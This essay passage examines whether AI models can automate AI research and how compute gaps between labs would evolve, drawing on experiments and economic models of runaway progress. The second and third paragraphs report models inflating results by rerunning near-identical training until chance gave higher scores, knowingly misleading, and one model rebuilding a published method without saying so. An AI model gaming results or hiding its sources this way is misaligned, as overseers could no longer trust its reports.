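*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that directly tests whether AI models can invent a training method. Epoch AI chose a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two AI models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method that beat a strong older one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the budget in TasteVal, and no internet access.

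On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But the method slowed training a lot, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If people have to check every result carefully enough to catch this, human labour remains scarce however many AI researchers a lab can run.

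Newer models did better but still didn't match the human result, even though SDPO was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the models by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

This tests only one invention, and matching a published paper is a high standard because papers describe projects that worked. Most human researchers with the same budget might have failed too. But the result is consistent with TasteVal's. Current models are good at tuning and combining known methods but have yet to show that they can invent new ones.

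TasteVal also leaves out choosing which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Safety proposals may be harder to judge than ideas for faster training, which researchers can eventually test.

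If people still invent new methods and choose which problems to work on, a lab with little compute but good researchers keeps part of its current advantage. Compute would then determine how fast a lab refines known methods, but finding new ones would still depend on its researchers.

### Where compute is scarce in the models of 2026

Economists have also begun to model automated research, although they study whether it can keep accelerating rather than how labs compare. Their results still matter for comparing labs, because the rich lab's lead never stabilizes if progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

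Cunningham and colleagues treat human labour, experiments and AI inference as separate inputs. In their calibration, progress keeps accelerating on its own if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, by spreading a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff over a 16-point rise in the index. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point has been increasing.

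In their framework, the productivity gain from a better model depends on the share of a lab's R&D budget spent on running AI researchers. Under their estimates, even in the most favourable case, a lab would have to spend more than half of that budget on AI researchers to get a 15% gain. They found no data on the share labs actually spend.

Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better judgement to this calculation. If AI directs all experiments and judgement keeps improving at the recent pace, the feedback would be strong enough in most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. But if a third of research spending still goes to people, the feedback would be too weak whenever experiments take more than about 30%. The result therefore depends on nearly full automation and on a trend that has lasted only a year.

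Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI labour a lab gets from each chip. A lack of either can hold research back. If AI does half of the tasks, human work on the other half limits total research to about six times its original level, even with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do more tasks but efficiency doesn't improve, the lab has to spread the same chips across more tasks.

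For progress to run away on fixed hardware, each doubling of cumulative research must at least double efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is a factor of 2.1, which is barely enough. The margin for capability is much larger. Progress ran away in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. The simulations cover ranges of published estimates, so 49% isn't the probability of runaway progress.

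The two models differ in which use of compute limits progress. In Tadepalli's model, the limit is the chips that run AI researchers, because the model doesn't include experiments. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the limit could be compute for experiments, inference or training runs, but they can't say which it will be because labs don't publish their spending on each.

They also describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only up to the size of model a lab can train. Automated researchers could then discover excellent methods that a lab with too little training compute couldn't use. But labs may have found so many scale-dependent methods because they were looking for ways to use growing training runs. Researchers with fixed hardware might look for other kinds.

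Neither model settles whether progress will run away, and this uncertainty matters for competition between labs even if progress never does. In the earlier example, raising p from 0.275 to 0.55 increased the rich lab's eventual lead from 10-fold to 170-fold, though progress didn't run away in either case. The closer returns are to the threshold, the more the lead depends on small differences in exponents that nobody can measure precisely.

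### Ege Erdil and the slower path

The AI researcher Ege Erdil has co-written much of the work that supports a slower path. In 2024, Erdil and two colleagues estimated that doubling cumulative research in computer chess produced 0.83 doublings of efficiency, a result Tadepalli cites. If software improves itself at this rate on fixed hardware, its progress slows down, because each efficiency gain adds less research than the next gain of the same size requires.

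Limited data is another reason to expect slower progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil among those who argue that a lack of high-quality data could hold back AI capabilities. Adding more AI researchers can't replace missing data about tasks that models have never practised, and a lab may have to collect that data from people at work.

Both points have good replies. Chess is a narrow field, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates are higher for computer vision (1.26) and language models (1.89). The uncertainty range for chess also extends to 1.12, which is above the threshold. As for data, Cunningham and colleagues note that AI systems could help build the practice tasks used in the later stages of training, where much of the new data now goes.

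Recent events also suggest a faster path. Cotra calculates that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic compounds. Mowshowitz notes that METR has so far seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

But Anthropic's compute was growing quickly during that acceleration, so the acceleration isn't evidence of what AI researchers could do with fixed hardware. Erdil's estimate is more directly relevant to that question, but it comes from a field that may have little in common with language models. The simple extrapolation also depends on the acceleration compounding, and a year of data from one company is too little to show that it will.

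If Erdil is right, human researchers and purchased chips will matter for longer, and the richer lab's lead should level off. On the faster path, being a few months ahead when research becomes fully automated could matter more than today's compute gap.

### Which findings carry over

| Finding from today's labs | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs produce better models | Yes | Better models also become better researchers |
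| Some methods work only in large models | Yes | This is a property of the method, whoever discovers it |
| Some labs with many chips have mediocre algorithms | Partly | Poor priorities still waste chips, but a shortage of good staff matters less |
| Ten times the compute makes research about 2.8 times as fast | No | Compute also pays for researchers, which raises the ratio to between 5 and 10 |
| Chinese labs are about seven months behind | No | Their own researchers and copying from other labs both helped to keep the lag short |
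| Labs with little compute can afford the experiments behind an important innovation | Only in part | Each project would still be affordable, but AI could propose far more of them than a poor lab can test |
| Followers can copy much of the leader's progress | Unknown | It depends on how much labs hide and how quickly AI can rebuild a method |
| Good judgement saves compute | Unknown | It narrows the gap only if the poor lab has better judgement than its competitor |
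| A compute advantage leads to a limited lead, not permanently faster progress | Unknown | It depends on whether returns to automated research are below the threshold |

DeepSeek's success in keeping up with much richer labs is the clearest example of a result that may not last. It depended partly on excellent researchers, and a lab can't get more of them by buying chips. Once a competitor can run thousands of AI researchers of similar quality, a small group of exceptional people gives a lab less of an advantage, unless those people are still better than AI at inventing methods or choosing problems.

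How soon today's comparisons become outdated depends largely on how much research compute labs devote to AI researchers. In the formula used here, a fully automated lab would do best by using 38% to 55% of its research chips for AI researchers, depending on the penalty for parallel work, and the rest for experiments. OpenAI's share for internal coding rose a hundredfold in the first half of 2026, so it must have been at most 1% before then, but the company hasn't published its current level.
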